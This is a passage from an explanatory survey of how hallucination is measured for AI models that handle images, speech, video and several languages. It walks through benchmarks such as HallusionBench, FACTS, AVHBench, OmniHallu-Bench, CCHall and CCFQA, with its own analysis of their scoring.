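| CogVLM | 5.6% | 23.6% | 57.2% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 21.6% | 76.1% | 50.1% |

GPT-4V, OpenAI's late-2023 model, has the lowest hallucination rate by object, but Qwen-VL and CogVLM have lower rates by description. GPT-4V mentioned more of what was in the pictures, so it had more chances to make a mistake in each description.

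The models then answer yes-or-no questions about objects, their attributes and whether two things are in direct contact. AMBER calculates F1 with "no" as the positive class, which reverses the preference built into POPE's score. For the invented models above, F1 would be 70% for A and 80% for C. But the questions about whether an object is present appear to concern only absent objects, so a model that always answered "no" would get all of them right.

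GPT-4V rejected 90% of the absent objects, while mPLUG-Owl rejected only 9%. GPT-4V did worse on questions about attributes, answering 80% correctly.

### Seeing and expecting

A model may wrongly mention a fork because it mistook something in the picture for one, or because forks often appear in sentences about food. Rohrbach and colleagues investigated this by comparing captions with the predictions of two simple programs, one that used only the image and one that used only the preceding words. For a caption that wrongly added a fork to a plate of broccoli, the word-based program predicted "fork" and the image-based one did not. In general, the captioning models that hallucinated more made errors closer to the word-based program's predictions.

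*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests this more directly by editing images. It has 1,129 yes-or-no questions about 346 images, 181 of which are altered versions of others. One altered map of the United States, for example, swaps Delaware and Arizona. GPT-4V gave the same answer about which state was farther north with this map as without one. That answer was right for the real country but wrong for the altered map, so the model seems to have relied on what it had learned in training.

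Guan and colleagues sort the failures with a decision tree. They call an error a "language hallucination" if the model answers correctly for the original image, or with no image, and then repeats that answer for an edited image that makes it wrong. A confident wrong answer with no image also counts as one. They call an error a "visual illusion" if the model misreads the original image, or changes its answer after the edit and is still wrong. Some failures are mixed or uncertain.

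When people marked the answers, GPT-4V was right on about 80% of the easier questions and 38% of those with edited images. It answered 31% of questions correctly for every version of the image. Of its failures, 22% were language hallucinations, 46% were visual illusions and 32% were mixed.

The first category probably includes some perception errors. A model will also give the same answer twice if it fails to detect an edit that reverses the correct answer. Asking the model to describe the altered part of the image would help separate the two causes. If it reports that Delaware is in the south-west and still answers from memory, it detected the change but didn't use it in its answer.

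### A harder test for frontier models

The tests described so far mostly cover things that a person can see at a glance. Google DeepMind's FACTS suite, a set of four factuality tests released in December 2025, includes one with more varied questions about images. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes about 1,500 questions, roughly half of them kept private. The questions cover charts, detailed descriptions, reasoning about scenes and object identification.

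For each question, people wrote a list of relevant facts and marked some as essential. A judge model then makes two decisions about each answer:

- **Coverage:** whether the answer includes the essential facts. The threshold appears to be half of them.
- **No contradiction:** whether the answer avoids contradicting the listed facts, common knowledge or the image.

An answer counts as accurate only if it passes both checks. In one example, a model's detailed description of a mural of the letters A to I included all four essential facts but failed because it placed the artist's signature in white on the mural. The signature was in black below the mural.

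Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 46.9%, Gemini 3 Pro 46.1%, GPT-5 44.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 39.2%. The margin of error is about 3.5 points, so the first three are effectively tied. Subtracting accuracy from 100% would not give a hallucination rate, because some answers fail only for leaving something out. The published scores allow a breakdown:

| Model | Accurate | Incomplete only | Contradiction only | Both faults |
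|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 11% | 22% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 21% | 16% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 12% | 23% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 26% | 6% | 32% | 36% |

GPT-5 contradicted something in 35% of its answers and Gemini 3 Pro in 43%, so GPT-5 hallucinated less despite slightly lower accuracy. Gemini's answers were more often complete, and an answer with more facts has more chances to include an error.

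The judge makes a lot of mistakes. Human annotators agreed with only 63% of the contradictions it reported, and it missed 22% of the contradictions they found. It also rejected 36% of the answers that people considered complete, which would lower every model's accuracy.

If the judge made these errors equally often on every model's answers, the Rogan–Gladen formula would give a true contradiction rate of 29% for GPT-5 and 41% for Gemini 3 Pro, widening the gap from 7 points to 12. But nobody seems to have published the judge's error rates for each model separately, so this is only a rough correction.

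The table shows launch results, and newer models have since replaced those listed. Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for machine-learning competitions, runs the tests and keeps the leaderboard open to new models.

### Failing to see and failing to know

Describing the mural mostly requires perceiving the image accurately. Other FACTS questions also require knowledge that isn't in the picture. In one, the model had to identify a Mexican locomotive from a picture and say when it was introduced. It named the railway and the number correctly but gave the wrong year, an error that better perception wouldn't have prevented. The question may also be at fault, since "introduced" could refer to either the type of locomotive or this particular one, and the model gave a different date for each.

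Another question asks for the genus of a brown butterfly. The correct answer is *Racta*, but the model said *Thymelicus*. It had recognised the right family from the hooked antennae. It may have missed a detail that distinguishes the two genera, or it may never have learned what *Racta* looks like, and the answer alone can't show which.

CHAIR, POPE and AMBER mainly test perception, because the objects in them are familiar. HallusionBench includes questions that a model could answer from memory, and tries to separate errors of perception from errors that come from memory. FACTS combines perception and knowledge in a single score. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) describes the image test as requiring models to combine what they see with what they already know.

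A follow-up question can separate failures to identify the subject of an image from failures to recall facts about it. Suppose a model sees 100 photographs of animals, buildings and trains, and must give one fact about each. It gets 45 right, or 65 when the prompt also names the subject. It lacks the other 35 facts, or at least can't recall them, and it misses 20 more without the name because it can't identify what it sees. The hints in ECLeKTic worked in much the same way. The distinction matters because a web search could supply a locomotive's date but wouldn't correct a misread colour.

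### Are models worse with images than with text?

Google DeepMind notes that scores were generally lower on the image test than on the other three. The table compares the image scores with those from two of the text tests, one where models answer short factual questions from memory and one where they write long answers based on a document.

| Model | Images | Questions from memory | Answers from a document |
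|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 76% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47% | 63% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-5 mini | 42% | 16% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41% | 31% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 31% | 62% |

Seven of the 15 models scored higher on image questions than on questions answered from memory, so the image test isn't the hardest for every model. The comparison also depends on how the questions were chosen, because the researchers kept only memory questions that were challenging for a group of open models. With easier memory questions, more models would have scored higher from memory than with images.

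Answering from a document is a closer comparison, because both tests require a model to base its answers on supplied material. Thirteen of the 15 models scored lower with images than with documents. But many image questions also require outside knowledge, which the document questions don't. The scoring differs too, and the image judge rejected complete answers at a high rate, which may explain part of the gap.

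A lack of general knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason for the low image scores. GPT-5 mini scored 40 points below GPT-5 on questions answered from memory but only about 3 points below it on images. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the error rate on questions answered from memory fell by about a third, while the image score stayed the same. The image test may depend on more specialised knowledge, such as how to recognise a rare butterfly, so these comparisons don't prove that poor visual perception is the problem.

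A fairer test would put the same information in an image and in text, then ask the same question about each and mark the answers the same way. For example, a model could answer questions about a bar chart and about a table of the same numbers. If it got 80% right with the table and 60% with the chart, the 20-point difference would come from reading the chart. This works for charts, maps and photographed documents, but not for the butterfly, because any written description would either leave out details that matter or interpret part of the image for the model.

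## How is hallucination about sound and video measured?

Speech, unlike a photograph, can be put into writing almost completely, so researchers can compare a transcription system's output word by word with an accurate transcript. The system hallucinates when it writes words that nobody said. The usual score counts these words but doesn't distinguish them from spoken words that the system transcribed incorrectly.

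### Word error rate

That score is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substituted words + inserted words + missing words) / words actually spoken

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model. A speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper transcribed this as "Take the bread and add butter", then added an invented nine-word sentence about combining softened butter in a mixing bowl. With two substitutions and nine insertions for six spoken words, the word error rate is 11/6, or 183%.

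In a longer recording, the invented sentence would barely change the score. If someone speaks 1,000 words, ten invented words raise the error rate by one percentage point, the same as ten misheard words. But a fluent invented sentence gives readers no clue that it is wrong, whereas they can easily work out that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins", as Koenecke and colleagues note.

Word error rates also depend on how researchers clean up the text before comparing it. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied six services' October 2023 transcripts of speakers with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Whisper had a lower error rate than Amazon's service when the researchers cleaned the text lightly, but a higher one once they had removed filler words, fragments and repetitions.

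### Sentences that nobody said

Koenecke and colleagues looked directly for invented sentences in Whisper's transcripts of 13,140 short segments from English interviews. The speakers, some with aphasia and some without, retold fairy tales or described pictures, among other tasks. The researchers ran every segment through Whisper twice in April and May 2023. Invented text usually changed from one run to the next, so they searched for segments where the two transcripts differed and contained extra words, then checked these by hand.

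In 187 segments (1.4%), they confirmed a hallucination in at least one of the two runs. Of the 26,280 transcripts, 312 (about 1.2%) had confirmed hallucinations. Both rates are probably too low, because the search missed any hallucination that was identical in both runs.

About 38% of the 312 transcripts contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as invented violence, a made-up illness or a link to a website. In one, a speaker retelling Cinderella trailed off, and Whisper added "Thank you for watching!"

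Whisper hallucinated in more segments from people with aphasia, but the comparison depends on the unit of measurement. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the published averages for segment length and word count.

| Segments with a hallucination | Speakers with aphasia | Other speakers |
|---|---|---|
| As a share of all segments | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Per hour of audio | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Per 1,000 words spoken | 1.4 | 0.8 |

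People with aphasia speak more slowly, so an hour of their speech contains fewer words and fewer segments. The hallucination rate per word matters most to someone dictating a message, and Whisper's was almost twice as high for speakers with aphasia.

Koenecke and colleagues suspected that long pauses trigger hallucinations. Among speakers with aphasia, pauses and other non-vocal sound made up 42.4% of the average segment with a hallucination and 40.6% of the average segment without one. For the other speakers, the figures were 16.2% and 15.4%. These differences are small, so pauses are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

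By December 2023, Whisper hallucinated on only 12 of the 187 segments. This looks like a real improvement rather than luck, since 125 of the segments had produced hallucinations in both earlier runs. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced no comparable hallucinations on these segments, but the comparison favours them because the researchers had selected segments on which Whisper failed. A modified version of Whisper described in *CrisperWhisper* (2024) produced no harmful hallucinations on the same audio files but got stuck repeating itself on 10 recordings.

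Rates for whole conversations are much higher. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented sentences in four of 16 transcripts. In one, a woman described her mother's death and Whisper added a line about a much-loved wife. A whole conversation, like a long caption, gives a model more chances to make an error, so the 25% rate doesn't necessarily mean that Whisper is worse in Swiss German.

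### Recordings without speech

Newer tests often use recordings in which nobody speaks. The correct transcript is empty, so any text the system writes is a hallucination. Word error rate can't measure this because it divides by the number of words in the correct transcript, which is zero. Researchers instead report the share of recordings for which the system writes anything.

Results for the same model vary widely. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) examines how the type and length of a non-speech sound affect Whisper. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that the large-v3 version wrote text for 40.3% of the recordings in the 2025 study. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*,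 measured 86.9% for large-v3 on a different set of recordings.

The mix of sounds may explain part of the gap. For example, *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) uses 1,810 clips: 600 of music, 1,168 of other sounds and only 42 of the background noise in a quiet room. An average over all these clips would be a poor measure of hallucination when a speaker pauses.

Other recent systems also write text when nobody speaks. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, reports that Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and Funasr-ASR did so for 25% to 29% of noise recordings. The paper's own system did so for only 4.5%, but its developers also put together the test set.

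A system that never wrote anything would score a perfect 0%, so these tests also need a measure of accuracy on real speech. Aparin and colleagues adjusted Whisper's internal activity and cut its hallucination rate from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small rise in word errors on speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of over 80% with no loss of accuracy on speech.

### Sounds suggested by the picture

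A video's picture and soundtrack can suggest different things. For example, a hammer may lie silently on a workbench, or a dog may bark off camera. *AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2024) tests models on such cases with 2,136 videos and 5,302 yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes. Some questions ask whether an object is visible when the model can only hear it, some ask whether a visible object is making a sound, and others ask whether the picture and soundtrack belong together. To create more mismatches, the researchers gave 1,030 of the videos a soundtrack from another video.

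A tagging program listed what was visible, and GPT-4 combined its tags with existing captions to sort objects into those seen, heard or both. Human annotators then checked the results and corrected about 20% of the answers.

Most of the first six models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and Video-LLaMA answered yes to almost every question. X-InstructBLIP got only 18% of the questions about visible objects right. Reversing all its answers would have given it 82%, so the researchers may have prompted it incorrectly or misread its replies.

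Three later models did better. The table shows their results on questions about sounds, with and without the picture. An "absent sound" is one that a visible but silent object might make. The rates for absent sounds are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Real sounds accepted, with picture | Absent sounds accepted, with picture | Real sounds accepted, sound only | Absent sounds accepted, sound only |
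|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 95% | 69% | 94% | 64% |
| Video-SALMONN | 77% | 47% | 57% | 24% |
| Video-LLaMA2 | 87% | 38% | 76% | 17% |

Kim, Oh and colleagues conclude that combining picture and sound confuses models and causes hallucinations. The results for Video-LLaMA2 support this, because adding the picture more than doubled its hallucination rate and lowered its overall accuracy from 80% to 74%. For Video-SALMONN, the picture increased "yes" answers about real and absent sounds by similar amounts, so its accuracy hardly changed. Gemini Flash answered "yes" for 64% of absent sounds without the picture and 69% with it. The picture explains very little of that hallucination rate, and a general tendency to answer "yes" to questions about sound explains more.

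Gemini Flash did much better in the other direction. It accepted only about 14% of the objects that it could hear but not see.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the picture and soundtrack with written descriptions, and the original six models improved. OneLLM's accuracy on questions about visible objects rose from 54% to 77%. This suggests that the models had trouble perceiving the inputs. But the descriptions came from two specialised models that were already better at the questions than most of the six, so those two may have done the difficult part.

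Video-LLaMA's accuracy also rose after Kim, Oh and colleagues improved how it processes sound and trained it on questions like those in the benchmark. It went from 50% to 84% on questions about visible objects and from 50% to 77% on questions about sounds, but reached only 56% on whether a picture and soundtrack matched. Some of the gain may have come from practice with the format, though the model also improved from 44% to 58% on a separate set of questions.

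### Two proposed causes

Leng, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Multi-Modalities*, tried to separate the causes of these errors. Their benchmark has 1,200 samples in six groups of 200. For each sample, the model answers one question about something that is present and one about something that isn't.

The first proposed cause is that models rely too heavily on what one input usually implies. For example, a model given the sound of thunder may report lightning that the video doesn't show. Language can have the same effect. When a video showed someone wearing shoes on their fingers, models described the shoes as being on the person's feet.

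The second is a false association learned from training data. If recordings of dogs usually come with captions about barking, a model may report barking when the dog only whimpers. A model may also claim to see trees because it hears birdsong.

The table shows the share of questions to which each of two models answered yes. The first three rows are for tests of the first cause, and the last three are for tests of the second.

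| What might mislead the model | Gemini 1.5 Pro, present | Gemini 1.5 Pro, absent | Video-LLaMA2, present | Video-LLaMA2, absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture suggests a sound | 83% | 66% | 62% | 25% |
| Soundtrack suggests a sight | 91% | 18% | 80% | 10% |
| Common sense suggests a sight | 79% | 39% | 58% | 57% |
| Sights that often go together | 91% | 10% | 75% | 14% |
| Sounds that often go together | 94% | 86% | 78% | 6% |
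| Sights and sounds that often go together | 86% | 33% | 78% | 2% |

Gemini did worst on sounds that often occur together. These tests included no picture, so a misleading picture can't explain the errors, just as it can't explain Gemini Flash's errors in AVHBench.

There is some evidence for both causes. When Leng and colleagues blurred a video of a silent hammer, a model became less likely to report the sound of hammering, though this result comes from a single example. Across three open models, false answers were also more common for things that often appeared together in captions.

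The size of the language model affected the two causes differently. When LLaVA-OneVision's language model was increased from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, its hallucination rate fell from 45% to 25% on the common-sense questions, but only from 9% to 7% for sights that often go together.

But the causes overlap, because a model that reports hammering absent from the audio could be relying on the picture or on an association between hammers and hammering. The type of question may matter more than either cause. In the last group in the table, Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 10% of the absent objects and 56% of the absent sounds.

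### One benchmark for images, video and sound

*OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced OmniHallu-Bench, a benchmark of 10,000 samples. Half of the samples involve images, 30% video and 20% sound. In 60% of all samples, a model has described an image, video or recording, and in the other 40%, a model has generated one from a written prompt. A hallucination in generated media is a mismatch with the prompt, such as a missing object.

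A language model split each description or prompt into claims, and three annotators decided whether each claim was hallucinated. Annotators curated 4,000 samples and audited 6,000 that came from models. The researchers kept a sample only if all three annotators agreed, which removed about 24%. Requiring agreement makes the labels more reliable but probably also excludes many of the hardest cases.

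The published hallucination rate is 39% for descriptions and 48% for generated media, apparently counted by sample. Yang and colleagues don't break these rates down by type of input. Their main results show how well detectors find the hallucinations.

Their own detector has several models check each claim, and GPT-5.2 weighs the evidence. The score averages two F1 scores, one for finding hallucinated claims and one for recognising supported ones, so a detector can't score well by flagging every claim.

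| Input | Detector, descriptions | Detector, generated media | Best single model, descriptions | Best single model, generated media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 83% | 82% | 77% | 75% |
| Video | 77% | 76% | 70% | 68% |
| Sound | 74% | 73% | 66% | 65% |

Yang and colleagues found that detection gets harder from images to video to sound, but they acknowledge that part of this gradient comes from their tools. The checkers for images and video included models with more than 70 billion parameters, while those for sound were much smaller. When they used checkers of 7 to 8 billion parameters for video, the scores fell to 63% for descriptions and 59% for generated videos, well below the scores for sound. The order of video and sound therefore depends on the size of the checkers.

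The items aren't equally difficult either. Video descriptions contain 5.6 claims on average, compared with 3.5 for sound. Within generated video alone, the hallucination rate rose from 23% for short prompts with one action to 40% for long prompts with four or more. A fairer comparison would use similar claims about the same events in each type of input, with equally capable checkers.

GPT-5.2 also gives the new detector an advantage over the older methods. With GPT-4.1 instead, the detector scored 78.4% on image descriptions, below the 78.9% of an existing method that also used GPT-4.1. It still beat the single models on video and sound, but by less than two points.

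### Events and their order

A model can identify the right objects and actions in a video but describe them in the wrong order. Yang and colleagues examined 50 of their detector's mistakes for each task. The video mistakes mainly involved the order of events, skipped steps and wrong causes, especially when the evidence was spread over distant frames. The detector was also worse at judging claims about events than claims about objects.

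A model may miss an event because none of the frames it is given show it. Leng and colleagues gave GPT-4o ten evenly spaced frames from each video. In their tests of things that are often seen together, GPT-4o recognised 97% of the objects that were present but only 78% of the events. In a one-minute video, ten frames are about six seconds apart, so a two-second action would fall between them about two-thirds of the time.

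AVHBench also doesn't test whether models can place events in time, which is harder than recognising them. Suppose a video shows a woman locking a door and then picking up a bag. A test of order could pair the question "Did she lock the door first?" with "Did she pick up the bag first?" A model that recognises both actions but ignores their order might answer yes to both and score 50%, so it should get credit only if both answers are right. A second video with the actions reversed would show whether the model is relying on the order in which people usually do these things.

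### Which models have the tests covered?

The commercial models in these comparisons are mostly old. AVHBench includes results for Gemini Flash. Leng and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Reka Core on both sound and video, but tested GPT-4o only on video frames.

OmniHallu-Bench is newer, but GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro described only images for it. Open models wrote all of its video and sound descriptions. None of the three papers reports results for Anthropic's Claude models, or hallucination rates on sound or video for any leading model released in 2026.

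## What happens when the language and the type of input change together?

Most multilingual tests use only text, and most tests with images or sound use only English. But people also ask questions in Swahili about photographs and speak their questions in Korean. A model that is somewhat worse in Korean and somewhat worse with speech might be much worse with spoken Korean.

To find out, researchers can ask the same questions under four conditions. Here is an example with invented scores:

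| | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Written question | 80% | 60% |
| Spoken question | 70% | ? |

Switching to Korean lowers the score by 20 points, and switching to speech lowers it by 10. If the two losses add up, the model will score 50% with spoken Korean. If each switch removes a fixed proportion of the correct answers, it will score 52.5%. A score of 35% would mean the two difficulties make each other worse.

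### One picture, two languages

Some tests change only the language of the question. *Mitigating Multilingual Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Qu, Song and colleagues, 2024) extends POPE, AMBER and another image benchmark to cover 13 languages. POPE tests whether a model can tell if an object is in a photograph. The photograph and the correct answer stay the same, so any change in the score must come from the language or from the quality of the translation and marking. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, was right more than 85% of the time in English but less than 70% in most other languages.

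Many of the model's wrong answers made no claim about the picture. It sometimes replied "YesNo" or wrote something irrelevant, and in Ukrainian over 35% of its replies didn't follow the instructions. A model that gave unusable replies to 35% of the questions and got 90% of the rest right would score 58.5%, even though it processed the pictures well.

In *CLAIM*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) translated POPE into seven languages. To check the translations, they translated 100 questions per language back into English, and the models always gave the same answers as they had to the original English questions. They also tried to correct the language gap without retraining the model. They measured the average difference in LLaVA's internal activity between questions in English and in another language about the same image, then added that difference whenever a question came in that language. The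 table shows accuracy on the random version of POPE and on the harder adversarial version, which asks about absent objects that often occur alongside the ones in the picture.

| Language | LLaVA-1.5, random | LLaVA-1.5, adversarial | Corrected, random | Corrected, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.5% | 85.2% | – | – |
| Chinese | 81.0% | 73.4% | 86.5% | 77.7% |
| Portuguese | 79.0% | 73.7% | 85.4% | 79.7% |
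| Russian | 72.3% | 66.1% | 87.5% | 79.4% |
| Bulgarian | 72.2% | 65.9% | 80.5% | 74.6% |
| Spanish | 63.0% | 62.9% | 87.3% | 83.3% |

LLaVA's Spanish errors probably came mostly from rejecting objects that were in the image, which is not hallucination, although Ye and colleagues describe these gaps as multilingual object hallucination. The adversarial version, which makes the absent objects more misleading, had almost no effect in Spanish, most likely because the model rejected nearly all of them, along with about three quarters of the objects that were there. In Chinese, accuracy fell by almost 8 points in the adversarial version, so the model did accept more absent objects there.

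After the correction, Spanish accuracy rose by more than 20 points but began to fall in the adversarial version. The correction may therefore have made LLaVA more likely to say yes in general, which could have increased hallucination even as accuracy rose. A correction calculated from Chinese worked almost as well in Spanish, which also suggests a general shift. Separate figures for present and absent objects would show whether this happened.

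The language gap also varies between models. On these photographs, LLaVA-1.5 and the later LLaVA-NeXT both had an English accuracy of 87%, averaged over all three versions of POPE. In the other five languages, LLaVA-NeXT averaged 83% and LLaVA-1.5 averaged 72%. But on two other collections of photographs, LLaVA-NeXT's Spanish accuracy was mostly about 67%.

None of these results shows whether the language and the image make each other's effects worse, because there is no matching test without images. A model that is bad at Spanish in general would produce the same gap.

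### Text inside the picture

When the answer is written in the picture, translating the question changes only part of the text the model has to read. Suppose a photograph shows a Vietnamese menu and the question is how much the coffee costs. A model given the question in English still has to read the menu in Vietnamese. Replacing the words in the photograph would also change their length, their lettering and perhaps the layout, and the edited menu might be easier or harder to read than a real one.

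*MUST-VQA* (2022) translated questions about text in images but left answers in other languages to later work. MTVQA, a 2024 benchmark with nine languages, uses images whose text is in the same language as the question. This is closer to how people use such models, but the images differ between languages, so a lower score in Vietnamese could just mean that the Vietnamese images were harder.

Researchers could compare photographed and typed versions of the same menus, as with a chart and a table of the same numbers. Testing both versions in English and Vietnamese would show whether photographs increase hallucination more in Vietnamese than in English.

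### Two answers about the same picture

*CCHall* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tried to test both difficulties at once. The researchers took 900 items from each of four image datasets, two with questions and two with captions, for a total of 3,600. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote false answers by swapping in objects that weren't in the picture. Google Translate then produced versions in nine languages, and three people checked each item by translating it back into English. The checkers scored only 11 items below the pass mark, and the researchers redid these.

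Each item pairs an English answer with one in another language, and the model has to choose one of four labels. One picture shows a plumbing part on a wooden table, and the false answers replace it with a camera or a robot. If the second language is Spanish, the labels work like this:

| English answer | Spanish answer | Label | Average F1 of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plumbing part | Plumbing part | No hallucination | 65.9 |
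| Camera | Camera | Cross-modal only | 46.2 |
| Plumbing part | Camera | Cross-lingual only | 38.7 |
| Camera | Robot | Both | 35.3 |

CCHall's labels show which answers are wrong but don't explain why. For example, if an answer mentions a camera that isn't in the picture, the error is visual in either language, even when CCHall labels it "cross-lingual".

CCHall is also a recognition test with inserted errors, so its scores aren't hallucination rates. Without special prompting, the five models in the table averaged between 34% (InternVL2-8B) and 45% (Gemini 1.5 Flash), compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-4o scored 67.1%, or 77.5% when several AI agents debated the answer. All of these models are now old.

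Even 45% is below the 50% that a program able to process both languages could score without the picture. The program could check whether the two answers matched. If they did, only the first two labels in the table would be possible, and if they didn't, only the last two, so a guess between them would be right half the time. InternVL2-8B scored 26.5% without the picture, close to the 25% expected from guessing among all four labels, so it evidently gained almost nothing from comparing the answers.

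Zhang and colleagues treat the lowest F1, for items with both kinds of error, as a sign that the combination is especially hard, but the label itself may explain the score. Consider a model that checks each answer separately, catches 70% of the errors and never flags a correct answer. It would get 91% of items right when both answers name a camera, because catching either mistake is enough. It would get 70% right when only the Spanish is wrong, and 49% when the answers contain different errors, because it would have to catch both. These scores fall in the same order as those in the table, even though the model catches errors equally well in both languages.

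The published examples of GPT-4o's mistakes show that different problems can lower the score. In one, it misread the Welsh *delw* (statue) as "person". In another, it noticed that both answers wrongly mentioned a horse but chose the wrong label. It also rejected the French *beignets* as a translation of "donuts", which is at least debatable.

A fourth example contains a translation error. The English describes a "macro shot" of a gazelle, but the Swahili uses *risasi*, which means "bullet". Translating *risasi* back into English can give "shot" again, so the human check could easily miss the error.

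The choice of languages probably made the test easier too. The researchers sorted languages into three groups by the amount of available data, then chose the three from each group with the lowest translation error. This made Croatian, Welsh and Swahili the low-resource languages and left out those that translation programs handle badly. Models still did worst in the low-resource group.

### Spoken news in English, Russian and Kazakh

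Using speech adds steps at which a test can go wrong. For *Lost in Speech*, Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026) collected articles from Kazakhstani news sites and had language models write altered versions with contradictions, inventions or distortions, from mild to severe. The benchmark has 12,013 original and altered texts in English, Russian and Kazakh. Text-to-speech programs read them aloud, and speech recognition programs transcribed the recordings. Detectors then had to classify each item as original or altered without access to the source article.

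The table shows results for two text classifiers, mDeBERTa and RemBERT. Each score is the average of the F1 for altered texts and the F1 for unaltered texts.

| Language | Word error rate of transcripts | mDeBERTa, original text | mDeBERTa, transcripts | RemBERT, original text | RemBERT, transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7% | 84.3 | 84.1 | 86.0 | 81.5 |
| Russian | 9% | 84.1 | 82.7 | 84.5 | 76.7 |
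| Kazakh | 34% | 89.3 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 78.2 |

Both classifiers' performance dropped most in Kazakh, where the transcripts were worst. The change in language and the switch to speech seem to have made each other's effects worse, but the speech tools also differ in quality between languages. A Kazakh speaker checked 120 recordings and found major differences from the original text in 38% of them, so some recordings may no longer contain the error that the detector is supposed to find.

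Both classifiers did best on original text in Kazakh, even though it had the least data. This may be because they partly detect machine writing, since language models wrote all the altered texts and people wrote all the originals. To test this, the researchers had Gemini rewrite 290 true Russian articles without changing any facts. RemBERT flagged 35% of the originals and 100% of the rewrites, while mDeBERTa flagged 22% and 59%. But RemBERT also flagged all of the false Russian stories from a fact-checking site, and mDeBERTa flagged 96%, so they aren't detecting only machine writing. Those stories may still differ from news articles in style.

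Comparing languages here is also risky because Gemini wrote the Russian and Kazakh errors while GPT models wrote the English ones, and one set may be easier to spot.

The audio results are even harder to use. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a model that accepts sound, called virtually every item unaltered in both Kazakh tests, so its scores depended on how many items really were unaltered. It scored 83% on recordings, where 85% of items were unaltered, and 28% on transcripts, where 28% were. The gap therefore doesn't show that the model is better at listening than at reading. Aristombayeva and colleagues decline to compare audio with transcripts, partly for this reason.

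### The same questions in writing and speech

*CCFQA* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer comparison because it tests all four combinations. It uses 1,800 factual questions from existing datasets, excluding any that are ambiguous or whose answers change over time or between cultures. GPT-4.1 translated the questions. People checked the Chinese, English and Japanese versions directly, and the other languages by translating them back.

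Native speakers then recorded every question. The researchers transcribed the recordings with Whisper and asked the speakers to redo any whose transcripts had too many errors. The recordings are therefore clear, which makes the test easier than one that uses everyday speech.

The table shows accuracy on the 1,000 test questions when models answered in the language of the question. The other languages are Mandarin, Cantonese, French, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish, and their columns are averages calculated from the published scores.

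| Model | English, written | English, spoken | Other languages, written | Other languages, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.0% | 74.7% | 61.9% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 60.3% | 58.5% | 35.0% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 54.4% | 31.3% | 27.2% | 15.0% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 28.7% | 56.5% | 11.6% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 26.7% | 41.4% | 9.6% | 18.0% |

The cleanest evidence that speech input reduces accuracy more in languages other than English comes from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. It gave 3% fewer correct answers in English when the input was speech instead of text, and 16% fewer in the other languages. For GPT-4o mini, the losses were 9% and 43%, but the spoken test used a separate audio version of the model, which might be worse for other reasons.

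Qwen2-Audio shows no such effect. With speech, it lost 42% of its correct answers in English and 45% in the other languages, so the losses from changing the language and the type of input roughly multiply. The last two models did better with speech than with text in both columns. Their low written scores can't simply reflect a lack of knowledge, since they answered many more of the same questions correctly when the questions were spoken.

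The extra loss from speech also depends on the language. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B did equally well with written and spoken Mandarin, and lost only about a point in Russian and Cantonese. But its score fell from 40% to 26% in French and from 20% to 12% in Korean. French has plenty of text online, so the amount of text in a language doesn't reliably predict how well a model will understand it when spoken. The amount of French speech in the training data may matter more.

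Scores for different languages are harder to compare, partly because a judge model marked the answers. GPT-4o mini got 42% of the written Russian questions right when it answered in Russian, but about 60% when it answered them in other languages. It clearly understood many of the questions it got wrong in Russian, so either it had trouble writing answers in Russian or the judge marked Russian answers too strictly.

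Du and colleagues also publish "consistency" scores, which are easy to misread because they are ratios between two average scores, the smaller divided by the larger. GPT-4o mini and Phi-4-Multimodal both get 62.7% for writing versus speech, although speech lowered GPT-4o mini's average from 64% to 40% and raised Phi-4's from 14% to 22%. A model could score 100% if it got one half of the questions right in writing and the other half right in speech.

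### The same topics in words and pictures

*MVL-SIB* (Schmidt, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for images in 205 languages, though it tests topic matching rather than hallucination. In one task, the model sees a picture that represents a topic, such as sports, and chooses which of four sentences is about that topic. In the other, it reads sentences and chooses the picture that fits. Each task also has a version in which the topic's name replaces the picture.

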